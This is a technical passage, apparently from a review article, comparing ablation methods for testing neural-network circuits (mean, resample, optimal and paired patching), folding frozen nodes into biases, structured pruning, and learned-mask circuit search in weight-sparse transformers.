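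Causal scrubbing can't distinguish explanations that compute the same function in different ways. An explanation that a part of the network "sorts a list" passes the test no matter which sorting algorithm the network uses. To test a claim about the algorithm, the researcher has to include its intermediate steps in the explanation.

A more serious problem, which *Practical Pitfalls* calls *cancellation*, is that scrubbing can lower the loss on some inputs by as much as it raises the loss on others. One graph adds up a list of numbers but always returns a total that is 2 too high, so its mean absolute error is 2. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1. Under a false explanation, this number is irrelevant. When scrubbing resamples it, the error becomes 0 in a quarter of cases, 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100%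 of the loss.

Mean ablation would give the same wrong result. With the last number fixed at its mean of zero, the error is 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, so the average is again 2. The problem is how error is measured. With squared error, the average loss is 4 for the original graph, 5 with mean ablation and 6 with resampling, so both methods show that the last number matters. Comparing outputs with those of the original graph also shows this, because they change by 1 on average under either method. *Practical Pitfalls* recommends checking the loss on individual inputs, and warns that cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly on the task.

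### Fitting the constant to the network

Li and Janson approach the problem from the other direction. If different replacements do different amounts of damage, and none of them carries information about the input, then the excess damage can't come from the loss of information. They therefore use the constant that does the least damage, a method they call *optimal ablation*. Write $M(x)$ for the full model's output on input $x$, and $M_a(x)$ for its output with the node fixed at $a$. The optimal constant is

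$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's. For language models, Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. There is no general formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. If the loss is squared error and everything after the node is linear, $a^*$ is the mean, so optimal ablation can be seen as extending mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

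They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss than $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss with the node fixed at $a$. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its average loss is the average of $g$ over the values it takes. This average can't be below the minimum of $g$, which is $g(a^*)$.

The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, and also a set of nodes if we treat their activations as one long vector. In the example with the maximum, fixing both nodes at 1 gives the right output every time, even though this pair of values never occurs in normal use. An unnatural state can therefore also be harmless.

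Li and Janson divide the damage from a replacement into *deletion*, the loss of information about the current input, and *spoofing*, the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or combine conflicting signals into activations that never arose in training. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs with different labels and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the sensible output is 50% for each label, with a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead carries its activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. In the squared-error calculation, deletion and spoofing each account for half of the $2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}$.

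They ablated one attention head or MLP block at a time in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 11.1% of the loss from zeroing. The ratio of the first two figures suggests that resampling typically causes about 1.9 times as much loss as mean ablation. This is only a rough estimate, because each figure is a separate median, but it is close to the factor of two predicted for a linear reader.

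Li and Janson then searched for the best whole circuits under each replacement method. One method was *paired patching* (they call it counterfactual ablation), which takes the replacement from a matching prompt that differs in the relevant respect. For the indirect-object task, the matching prompt had different random names. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, those found with optimal ablation had 32% less loss than those found with paired patching, 62% less than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resampling.

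Li and Janson also scored the circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for the indirect-object task and for a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-built circuit on the indirect-object task and 42% less on the year task. With the other replacements, circuits smaller than the hand-built ones had 84–85% less loss on the first task and 70–84% less on the second. Li and Janson argue that careful manual work had probably found the important components, so a measure is more believable if these circuits score as nearly optimal under it.

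This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because fitted constants may also make up for some of what any circuit lacks, which would narrow the gap between good and bad circuits. Freezing all of GPT-2 small would take about 18,000 fitted numbers, with one vector for each head and MLP block. These numbers can't indicate which name is right on a particular prompt, but they can change how the kept nodes process the information they receive.

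Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But in the example with three modules, the best constant for M2 is the one that makes M3 take over. Mean ablation uses that value only if it happens to be the mean, whereas optimal ablation searches for it by gradient descent. Optimal ablation is therefore more likely than mean ablation to pass a circuit that relies on a backup.

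We can also use the proposition to interpret results. If a circuit fails with the best constants, it would fail with every input-independent replacement, so we can be confident that the frozen nodes carried information the circuit needs. This makes optimal ablation the most convincing way to reject a circuit. Resampling is the more convincing way to accept one, because a circuit that passes with resampling would also pass with the best constants.

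### What a benchmark found

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared three replacements as tools for finding circuits. Fitting the constants and the circuit together, as Li and Janson do, would have taken too much computation, so Mueller and colleagues first fitted the constants to minimise the average loss on the task, then used them in *edge attribution patching*. This method estimates each connection's importance by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of the performance measure, and keeps the connections with the highest scores.

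They built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. They evaluated every circuit with paired patching, whichever replacement they had used to find it. They averaged two quantities over all sizes, the faithfulness score and its distance from 1. They also tested whether the method could identify the right connections in InterpBench, a model trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. Qwen-2.5 0.5B in the table is a small open model from Alibaba.

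| Score | Model and task | Mean | Optimal | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 1 (lower is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Distance from 1 | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Distance from 1 | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Average faithfulness (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
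| Average faithfulness | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Average faithfulness | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Right connections (higher is better) | InterpBench | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the mean and the fitted constants give similar results, which holds for most rows, but for GPT-2 small's average faithfulness the fitted constants score 0.95 and the mean 0.29. Paired patching usually does best, which they expected because they also used it to evaluate the circuits. It scores slightly below the other two on InterpBench, where the score depends on the true connections rather than on a choice of replacement.

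The benchmark provides little evidence about Li and Janson's main claim, that fitted constants give a better measure of how much a circuit explains. Mueller and colleagues used the constants only to choose connections, and computed the final scores with paired patching. In choosing connections, they also assumed that each replacement has a linear effect, while optimal ablation is meant to help with nonlinear effects.

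### Why Gao and colleagues kept the mean

Gao and colleagues knew of Chan and colleagues' objections when they chose mean ablation for their weight-sparse transformers, and they reply to each one. They argue that an unnatural state matters only if the circuit depends on supposedly irrelevant nodes. Even then, they expect it to harm performance much more often than it helps. For the same reason, they think unpredictable effects will add noise and make circuits look worse on average, but will seldom make them look better than they are.

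This is a reasonable expectation for a circuit chosen in advance. It is less reasonable for a circuit found by search, because an algorithm that tries many masks and keeps those with low loss will favour the rare cases in which an unnatural value helps. There is some evidence that such cases occur. Gao and colleagues also measure loss against the right answer, not against the full model's output, so a change that happens to move the output towards the right answer can count as an improvement. After pruning, they also fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits. This corrects some of the distortion from freezing, but they say it is unclear whether the step is principled in general.

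They rely on the knock-out test to guard against removing variation that the model needs. If freezing the circuit ruins performance, the circuit must contain something the model uses. They say this makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the three-module example shows how it can fail. The wrong circuit, M1 and M3, passes the keep-only test. Freezing those two modules would probably also ruin performance, because the model needs M1, so the wrong circuit would pass both tests even though the intact model uses M2 and not M3.

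Gao and colleagues' best argument for the mean concerns paired patching. In one of their tasks, the model has to continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, which differs from pair to pair. One prompt might begin with `current = set()` and the other with `current = ""`. To find the type, the model has to copy the variable's name to the last token and match it with the earlier assignment.

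With paired patching, the nodes that copy the name receive the same name from the partner prompt. Freezing them changes nothing, so the test does not detect them. A mean over the whole pretraining distribution removes the name, and the circuit fails unless it includes those nodes. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that paired patching made good scores much easier to achieve but produced unsatisfying circuits.

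The example is a convincing argument against paired patching, but not against the proposal by Chan and colleagues to take the replacement from a random input. A random piece of Python code would usually contain a different variable name, so resampling would also detect the missing nodes. Detection depends on whether the replacement shares information with the current prompt, not on whether it is an average.

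Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is a weaker test than random resampling, but claim that the loss of faithfulness is "not so bad". They also say that their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that some version of causal scrubbing will ultimately be necessary for full confidence.

Their circuits meet the interchangeability requirement only on some tasks. To check whether the nodes carry simple yes-or-no information, they replaced each node's activation with one of two fitted values, depending on which side of a threshold it fell. The circuits often still worked, but the results were noisy and varied between tasks. A node can fail this check and still be understandable. For example, one node in their bracket-counting circuit has three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. But the check is less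 strict than causal scrubbing, which would require the circuit to keep working with any value from the same side of the threshold.

Gao and colleagues report from early results that requiring irrelevance alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. We should expect this if the kept nodes still respond to the frozen ones. With mean ablation, a circuit has to work with only one fixed set of values for the other nodes, and a search can choose nodes that suit those values. With resampling, the same circuit would have to work with different values on every run.

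## In what sense does freezing nodes compress the network?

A node frozen at its mean has the same value on every input, so the network doesn't need to compute it. We can delete the node if we pass its constant contribution on to the nodes that took it as input. The smaller network then gives the same outputs as the one with the node frozen. Engineers use this operation to make models faster and interpretability researchers use it to isolate circuits, but the two groups judge the smaller network very differently.

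### Folding a constant into a bias

Suppose the next layer computes $Wa + b$, where $a$ is the list of activations it receives, $W$ its weights and $b$ its biases. Column $j$ of $W$, written $W_j$, contains the weights on node $j$'s outgoing connections. If we fix node $j$ at a constant $c$, it contributes $cW_j$ on every input. We can therefore drop column $j$ and use the new biases

$$b' = b + c\,W_j$$

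A frozen node's output is constant, so we can add its contribution to the biases of the units it feeds. This is called *bias folding*. For example, suppose a node with a mean of 5 feeds two units through weights of 2 and −1, and the units have biases of 0 and 3. The new biases are 0 + 5·2 = 10 and 3 + 5·(−1) = −2. We can also delete the node's own bias and incoming weights, because nothing uses their result any more. If several nodes are frozen, we add up their contributions.

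Folding is exact, so any loss of performance comes from freezing the node, not deleting it. It works for any constant, including zero (which leaves the biases unchanged) and the fitted constants of optimal ablation. It doesn't work for resample ablation or paired patching, because the replacement changes from run to run and a fixed bias can't reproduce it. Those methods can be used to score a kept set, but they don't produce a smaller network with the same score.

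Deletions can also spread, because a kept node whose inputs are all frozen is constant too, and we can fold it in turn. But its constant value may differ from its own mean. Suppose a node is 0 on half of the network's inputs and 10 on the other half, and a later neuron subtracts 4 from that value and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The neuron outputs 0 and 6 equally often, so its mean is 3. If we freeze the earlier node at its mean of 5, the neuron outputs 1.

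### Where transformers complicate folding

An MLP neuron folds as easily as the node in the example, since its output passes through a linear map into the residual stream. A frozen value channel usually folds too, because an attention head's weights on the tokens sum to 1, and so the weighted average of a constant is that constant.

Query and key channels are harder because the head multiplies them. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

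$$s_{ij} = \sum_c q_{ic}\,k_{jc}$$

where $c$ runs over the head's channels. If we freeze one query channel at $\bar q$, its term becomes $\bar q\,k_{jc}$, which still varies with the key. We can delete the weights that compute the query, but the key channel has to stay. The string-closing head from Gao and colleagues, with its nearly constant query, is an example.

If we freeze the key channel at $\bar k$ instead, its term in the score is $q_{ic}\,\bar k$, which is the same for every position $j$. The head turns scores into weights with the *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding $t$ to every score multiplies all the exponentials by $e^t$, which cancels in the division. We can therefore delete the key channel and its matching query channel without adding a bias.

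This no longer holds if the head has an *attention sink*, a learned constant in the denominator that lets a head put some of its attention on nothing. Some of Gao and colleagues' models have one. Suppose two tokens both have a score of 0. Each gets a weight of 1/2 without a sink, or 1/3 with a sink that adds 1 to the denominator. If a frozen key adds 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to both scores, their exponentials double, and with the sink each weight rises from 1/3 to 2/5. The amount added depends on the query, so the head can still pass on information about the current token even though the key is constant.

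Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit uses a sink in this way. One head's query carries the nesting depth, and the head responds only when the product of query and key is well above the sink. A sink also stops a frozen value channel from folding exactly. In the example, the two weights sum to 2/3 before the change and 4/5 after it, so a constant value of 6 comes out as 4 and then 4.8.

Many current language models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. A key channel frozen before the rotation then adds different amounts to the attention scores at different positions, and these don't cancel. Most of Gao and colleagues' models have no positional encoding, so they avoid this problem.

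Normalisation creates a further dependence on the frozen nodes. RMSNorm divides every entry of the residual stream by the root mean square of all the entries. If a stream has two entries, a frozen 3 and a kept 4, the root mean square is about 3.54 and the kept entry becomes 1.13. Setting the frozen entry to zero would lower the root mean square to 2.83, and the kept entry would become 1.41. A frozen entry must therefore stay in the sum of squares even if no kept node reads it.

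Gao and colleagues freeze reads from the stream just after the normalisation, so each frozen read folds exactly into the next layer's biases. But the normalisation still uses the whole stream. An entry that no kept node reads can still vary with the input, which changes the scale of every kept signal. This may let a little information through despite the freezing, and a network that contained only the kept nodes would need another source for the right scale.

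Asiaee (2026) points out in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* that averages that differ by position don't fold into an ordinary bias either. They need a fixed text length and a stored table with a separate bias for each position. Wang and colleagues' indirect-object test would need 15 such tables, one for each template, and any head they kept at only one position would still need all its weights. Although their circuit has 1.1% of the network's nodes by their count, it would be much larger than 1.1% of the network's size. Gao and colleagues use one average per node for all positions, which does fold into an ordinary bias where the node's output enters a linear layer.

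### From dead units to faster models

Engineers were folding means into biases before interpretability researchers took up mean ablation. In his master's thesis, *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) called a unit dead if the network could do without it once a constant replaced it. He measured this with the *mean replacement penalty*, which sums the absolute change in loss on each input when the unit is fixed at its mean. Taking absolute values prevents improvements on some inputs from cancelling out damage on others, a problem that later affected causal scrubbing.

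Computing the penalty exactly takes a separate run for every unit, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has almost 300,000 units by Evci's count. He therefore estimated the penalty by multiplying each unit's distance from its mean by the slope of the loss, which gives estimates for all units in one backward pass. He used these estimates to prune a small classifier of handwritten digits in four rounds during training. The classifier shrank from 20,522 parameters to 4,019, and the pruned and unpruned versions both reached 98.42% accuracy.

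The results were worse with tanh, an activation function that squashes values into the range from −1 to 1. In one layer, pruning raised the loss by up to seven times as much as it did with ReLU, which only sets negative values to zero. Evci suspected that a unit whose value is usually near −1 or 1 shouldn't be fixed at a value in the middle. Chan and colleagues later raised the same worry about mean ablation, that it can put the network in states it never otherwise reaches.

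Five years later, *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied mean replacement to Meta's LLaMA models without retraining. The method scored each channel by its variance times the sum of its squared outgoing weights, deleted the lowest-scoring channels and folded their means into biases. Raw scores differed greatly between layers, so the method standardised them within each layer before comparing them.

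In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing 20% of the parameters raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text from 12.62 to 14.62, and removing 50% raised it to 31.80. The loss rose by about 0.15 and 0.92 nats per token, respectively, so removing half of the parameters did substantial harm. A competing method without mean compensation reached a perplexity of 366.43 at 50%, but it also chose channels by a different score, so the gap doesn't show how much the means contribute.

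*Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) still uses the same score and bias correction, but measures activations on text from several domains. It also prunes in steps, because each deletion changes the activations that later layers receive.

*Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) uses an even simpler score, the variance alone. The method ranks all the hidden MLP neurons in an image classifier by variance, deletes the lowest and folds their mean activations into the next layer's biases. In DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, each of these neurons has 768 incoming weights, 768 outgoing weights and a bias, so deleting one saves 1,537 parameters. The table gives the results on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, before and after ten more epochs of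 training (passes through the training data).

| MLP neurons deleted | Parameters (millions) | Speed-up | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.57 | 1.00 | 81.73% | – |
| 20% | 75.24 | 1.11 | 80.87% | 81.76% |
| 55% | 55.40 | 1.44 | 57.58% | 80.67% |

So many neurons can be removed partly because variance is spread very unevenly among them. Nearly 60% of the neurons, those with the lowest variance, account for only 10% of the total. But it matters where variance is measured. When Berisha and colleagues deleted half of the neurons, accuracy was 66.40% if they ranked neurons by variance after the activation function and 0.43% if they ranked them by variance before it. The function flattens large negative swings, so a neuron can vary a lot before it while the output passed to the next layer hardly varies.

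They also deleted the same low-variance half of the neurons without folding in the means, which amounts to zero ablation. Accuracy was 26.04%, compared with 66.40% when the means were folded in. This is clear evidence that the mean is a better replacement than zero in a full-sized network, at least for neurons chosen because they vary little. Ten epochs of fine-tuning almost erased the difference, with final accuracies of 80.62% and 80.99%.

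### A score that connects pruning with causal tests

Asiaee argues that pruning and circuit research perform the same operation and differ mainly in how they test the result. In *causal mechanism reduction*, a researcher treats the network as a causal model, in which earlier nodes determine each node's value. The researcher then replaces some nodes with constants or with linear functions of kept nodes, and folds the replacements into the remaining weights and biases.

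To choose the nodes, Asiaee asks how far each replacement moves the network's logits. If everything after node $j$ is linear, fixing it at $c$ changes the logits by $W_j(c - a_j)$. As with a single reader, the mean is the best constant, and it leaves an average squared change, the node's score, of

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\|W_j\|^2$$

where $\|W_j\|^2$ is the sum of the squared outgoing weights.

If the node with weights 2 and −1 alternates between 4 and 6, its variance is 1 and its score is 1·(4 + 1) = 5. An and colleagues had already used essentially this score in 2023, with the next layer's output instead of the logits. Asiaee adds an argument about what the score can guarantee and a test of whether it depends on arbitrary features of the network.

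The guarantee concerns *interchange interventions*. The researcher runs a second input, copies the activations of some kept nodes from that run into both the full and the reduced network, and checks whether the two networks still give the same top answer. Suppose the full network's top logit leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, and no logit differs between the two networks by more than $\varepsilon$. The leader can lose at most $\varepsilon$ and the rival can gain at most $\varepsilon$, so the answer can't change if $m$ is larger than $2\varepsilon$. With $D$ for the average squared distortion of the logits under these interventions, it follows that

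$$P(\text{disagreement}) \le P(m \le 2\varepsilon) + \frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If every margin is at least $\gamma$, the two networks agree in at least $1 - 4D/\gamma^2$ of cases. With margins of at least 4 and a distortion of 0.4, they agree in at least 90% of cases. With the same margins and a distortion of 4, the lower bound is 0.

Adding up the scores of individual nodes gives only a rough estimate of $D$. The sum is exact if the frozen nodes vary independently or push the logits in perpendicular directions, but neither is likely to hold throughout a trained network. Asiaee measured strong interactions between nodes in a small image classifier, at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recomputing a related score halfway through the pruning raised agreement from 58.4% to 61.4%.

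The other argument for the score is that rescaling a node doesn't change it. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a node's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing what the network computes. The node in the example would then alternate between 40 and 60, with outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1. Its variance rises from 1 to 100, but its weighted score is still 100·0.05 = 5. A method that ranks nodes by variance alone could delete this node in one version of the network and keep it in the other.

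Asiaee tested this on image classifiers by rescaling every node in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100. He used each method to choose half of the nodes to keep, once before the rescaling and once after. Overlap is the number of nodes in both kept sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves would have an overlap of about 1/3, since they share a quarter of the nodes and together cover three quarters. In the smaller classifier, the overlap was 0.35 for variance ranking and exactly 1.0 for the weighted score. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap for variance ranking was still only 0.37.

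The result for the weighted score follows from the algebra, and the rescaling was deliberately extreme, so the experiment doesn't show how badly variance ranking does on ordinary networks. On networks that Asiaee hadn't rescaled, the two rankings gave similar results. When each kept half of the nodes in the small classifier, agreement under interchange interventions was 67.5% for the weighted score and 66.6% for variance. Rescaling can affect only the ranking that decides which nodes to freeze, not the keep-only test itself. The node's mean rises by the same factor as its activations, so freezing it does the same damage in the original and rescaled networks.

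### What fine-tuning can hide

Asiaee also pruned DeiT-Tiny, a smaller version of DeiT-Base, on a 100-category version of ImageNet, where the unpruned model's accuracy was 84.62%. Each of six methods produced three models, which kept 75%, 50% and 25% of the MLP neurons in the last block. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, all 18 models were within 0.7 points of the original accuracy. The most accurate, at 85.30%, kept a randomly chosen 25% of the neurons.

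Recovered accuracy therefore doesn't show that a method kept the right nodes. One of the six methods replaced neurons with linear functions of the kept ones, and its models scored between 2.6% and 4.4% before fine-tuning, close to chance. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, they scored about 85%, like the others. The fine-tuning either restored what the models had lost or produced another way of doing the task.

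The experiment is a weak comparison of the methods. Random pruning scored between 83.2% and 84.6% before fine-tuning, so the last block probably had many neurons it didn't need. Asiaee also ran each combination only once.

Accuracy can also be misleading even when it barely drops. In a classifier of handwritten digits, Asiaee used the weighted score to choose which 384 or 256 of the 512 nodes in the last hidden layer to keep. Test accuracy was 98.1% with 384 nodes and 98.0% with 256, but agreement with the full network under interchange interventions fell from 95.2% to 78.2%. Some of this fall may come from the interventions themselves, which mix activations from different images and may give the deleted nodes more influence than they normally have. Even so, the 256-node network was clearly a worse model than the 384-node one of how the full network responds to changes inside it.

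### Compression for use and compression for explanation

Engineers compress a model to use less memory and computing time while keeping good accuracy on all the inputs that users will send. They can fine-tune the compressed model, and it doesn't matter to them whether it works the same way as the original. DeiT-Base, for example, must still recognise all 1,000 categories after it loses half of its MLP neurons.

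A circuit test has to rule out retraining because it examines the mechanism that the original network already has. If researchers could fine-tune the kept nodes before scoring them, a random quarter of the neurons in DeiT-Tiny's last block would pass. Gao and colleagues leave the kept weights unchanged and fit only a scale and a shift for the final logits.

The circuit also only needs to work on one narrow task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 on each. Their string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and does its task almost perfectly, but we shouldn't expect it to write any other code. The 20 tasks give 20 small networks, none of which could replace the model.

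Gao and colleagues do not save computing power either. They estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They want small circuits because a person can read them. At equal loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues treat this as a gain in interpretability, though they call circuit size "only a proxy" for it.

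Using the number of nodes or connections as a proxy assumes that each kept node has a role we can describe briefly. It counts a simple yes-or-no detector the same as a node with several meaningful levels, like the one for bracket depth, although the second may take much longer to explain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts remain spread over several nodes that also do other work. The count can also be too high, since fifty nodes that all do the same thing need only one description. In the bracket-counting circuit, Gao and colleagues merged some apparently redundant nodes by hand, but they warn that this can hide real differences between them.

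They therefore spent about one researcher-day interpreting each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. The bracket-counting circuit gave the best evidence that such an interpretation can be correct. By their account, the model measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over all preceding tokens. A long enough list should then dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists.

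Counting only the kept nodes also assumes that the frozen ones need no explanation. After folding, their contributions are constants in the biases, like the 10 and the −2 in the first example, and add nothing to the circuit's size. If the model needed nontrivial computation to produce those constants, or if the circuit depends on their particular values, a complete explanation would be longer than one that covers only the kept nodes.

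## How is the smallest sufficient set of nodes found?

The size of a circuit means little if a much smaller set of nodes would perform equally well. Wang and colleagues identified the 26 attention heads in their circuit by hand. That isn't practical with tens of thousands of nodes, so researchers now often use an algorithm that takes a task and a maximum loss and returns a mask showing which nodes to keep.

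Write $|m|$ for the number of nodes that a mask $m$ keeps, $L(m)$ for the task loss when all other nodes are frozen at their means, and $\ell$ for the highest loss that the researcher will accept. The problem is then

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^n} |m| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(m) \le \ell$$

A network with $n$ nodes has $2^n$ masks. For GPT-2 small divided into 158 nodes, that is about 4 × 10⁴⁷. Most of the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 entries. Reads from and writes to the stream alone account for 65,536 nodes, so the number of masks has almost 20,000 digits. Nobody can check them all, and testing nodes one at a time doesn't identify the smallest set, because how much a node matters depends on which others are kept. A published "smallest circuit" is therefore the smallest that some search found, and a smaller one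 may exist.

### Testing, ranking and learning

Suppose a network gives the right answer if node A works, or if nodes B and C both work, and a node fixed at its average activation counts as not working. The smallest sufficient set is A alone.

The most direct search starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, putting back any part whose removal does too much damage. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this method for connections in 2023. In the example, the result depends on the order of testing. If the search tests A first, it removes A, because B and C can still do the task, and then has to keep both. If it tests B first, it removes B, then C, and ends with A. The method needs at least one test for every part, so researchers have mostly used it with large units such as whole attention heads.

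Ranking nodes by gradient attribution, as edge attribution patching does for connections, is much faster because it scores all the nodes at once. But each score estimates the effect of changing one node while the others run normally. In the example, freezing any single node does no harm, so accurate scores would be zero for all three, and the ranking wouldn't show that the network needs at least one of them.

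In 2021, Steven Cao and colleagues used *learned masks* instead. They gave each switch an adjustable number and trained these numbers by gradient descent, keeping the network's own weights fixed. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so they used a smooth approximation to it. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues applied a similar method to the connections between nodes. They argued that earlier methods relied on inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations.

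A learned mask handles the example better than a ranking does because it won't discard all three nodes. If training switches A off first, B and C become important and their slopes rise, which keeps them on. If training switches B off first, C becomes useless and A becomes essential. The search can still end with two nodes instead of one, depending on where it starts.

Gao and colleagues credit Cao's group with finding circuits this way in ordinary models, but they think those circuits are too large for a person to interpret directly. Their own method therefore changes both the network and the search.

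### Training a network with few connections

OpenAI released the work in November 2025, and Gao and colleagues presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained transformers on Python code written by other language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

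The aim is to stop the network from spreading a concept over many units. A neuron that can read from only a few entries of the residual stream can use only the information in those entries, which encourages the network to collect related information in one place.

One part of these models remains dense, a table that adjusts the final logits according to the most recent token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which. The masks don't cover this table, so it presumably runs in every keep-only test. The table can't reveal the answer when both versions of a prompt end in the same token, as in the string-closing task, where the versions differ only in the opening quotation mark.

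### The search, step by step

Each neuron, each attention channel, and each read from or write to the residual stream is a node with one switch, which applies to all prompts and token positions. A neuron that reads from one entry of the stream and writes to another therefore counts as 3 nodes and 2 connections.

Each switch depends on a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1. The node is on if $\tau_i$ is positive and off otherwise. Training minimises

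$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\,|m|$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of keeping a node. The search for good settings starts with a price of 0.0001, at which removing 100 nodes is worth an increase of 0.01 in the task loss. The values of $\tau_i$ start close to 0.1 under these settings, so practically every node is on at the beginning.

To update a switch, the algorithm needs to know how the task loss would respond to it. Write $x_{it}$ for node $i$'s activation at token position $t$, $\mu_i$ for its mean, and $g_{it}$ for the slope of the loss with respect to the value that the node passes on. On one prompt, the formula for mean ablation gives

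$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} = \sum_t g_{it}\,(x_{it} - \mu_i)$$

This is an attribution score with the mean as the replacement. A simple ranking computes the scores once, in the intact network, while a learned mask recomputes them at every step with the current set of nodes frozen. The formula also works for a frozen node, so the search can restore it.

The remaining difficulty is that the step function, which turns $\tau_i$ into the switch, is flat on both sides of zero, so training with its true slope would never change $\tau_i$. Gao and colleagues keep the step function when they run the network, but compute gradients using the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. This *surrogate gradient* is deliberately inaccurate, but it is always positive, so training can still adjust $\tau_i$.

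Suppose the formula gives −0.02 for one node, averaged over the prompts, which means that switching it on should lower the loss by about 0.02. Adding the penalty of 0.0001 gives −0.0199, so training raises $\tau_i$ and the node stays on. If another node's score is −0.00005, the sum is +0.00005, so training lowers its $\tau_i$, and the node is frozen once $\tau_i$ falls below zero.

Because of the hard step, every run during training tests a circuit in which each node is either on or off. With a smooth approximation, a node might be 40% on during training, and rounding it to 0 or 1 afterwards could change the result. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth method similar to the one from 2021, and it didn't do better than their hard-step method.

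The number of nodes left at the end of training may not match the target loss, so the researchers adjust it by *bisection*. If 400 nodes give a loss below the target and 200 nodes give a loss above it, they try 300 and keep halving the remaining interval. The usual target of 0.15 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. Guessing evenly between two answers would give a loss of 0.69 nats.

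Pruned networks are often overconfident or underconfident, so the scale and shift that Gao and colleagues fit to the final logits can change the loss considerably. A circuit that always gives the right answer a logit 1 higher than the wrong answer's has a loss of 0.31, well above the target. Doubling its logits lowers the loss to 0.13 without adding any information to the circuit.

The result of pruning depends heavily on settings such as the penalty for each node kept, the learning rate and the starting values. Gao and colleagues therefore used an automatic tuner, which did 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, in 32 rounds of 8. The early rounds generally gave poor circuits and the later ones much better ones. A researcher who ran the algorithm only once could easily get a circuit several times larger than necessary and wrongly attribute its size to the network.

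With this tuning, learned masks gave much smaller circuits than a ranking by gradient attribution at every target loss that Gao and colleagues tried.

### How small are the circuits?

Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks include closing strings and brackets, choosing between `in` and a colon in a loop header, and using a file's name to decide whether a program should open it for reading or writing. Circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one with about the same pretraining loss.

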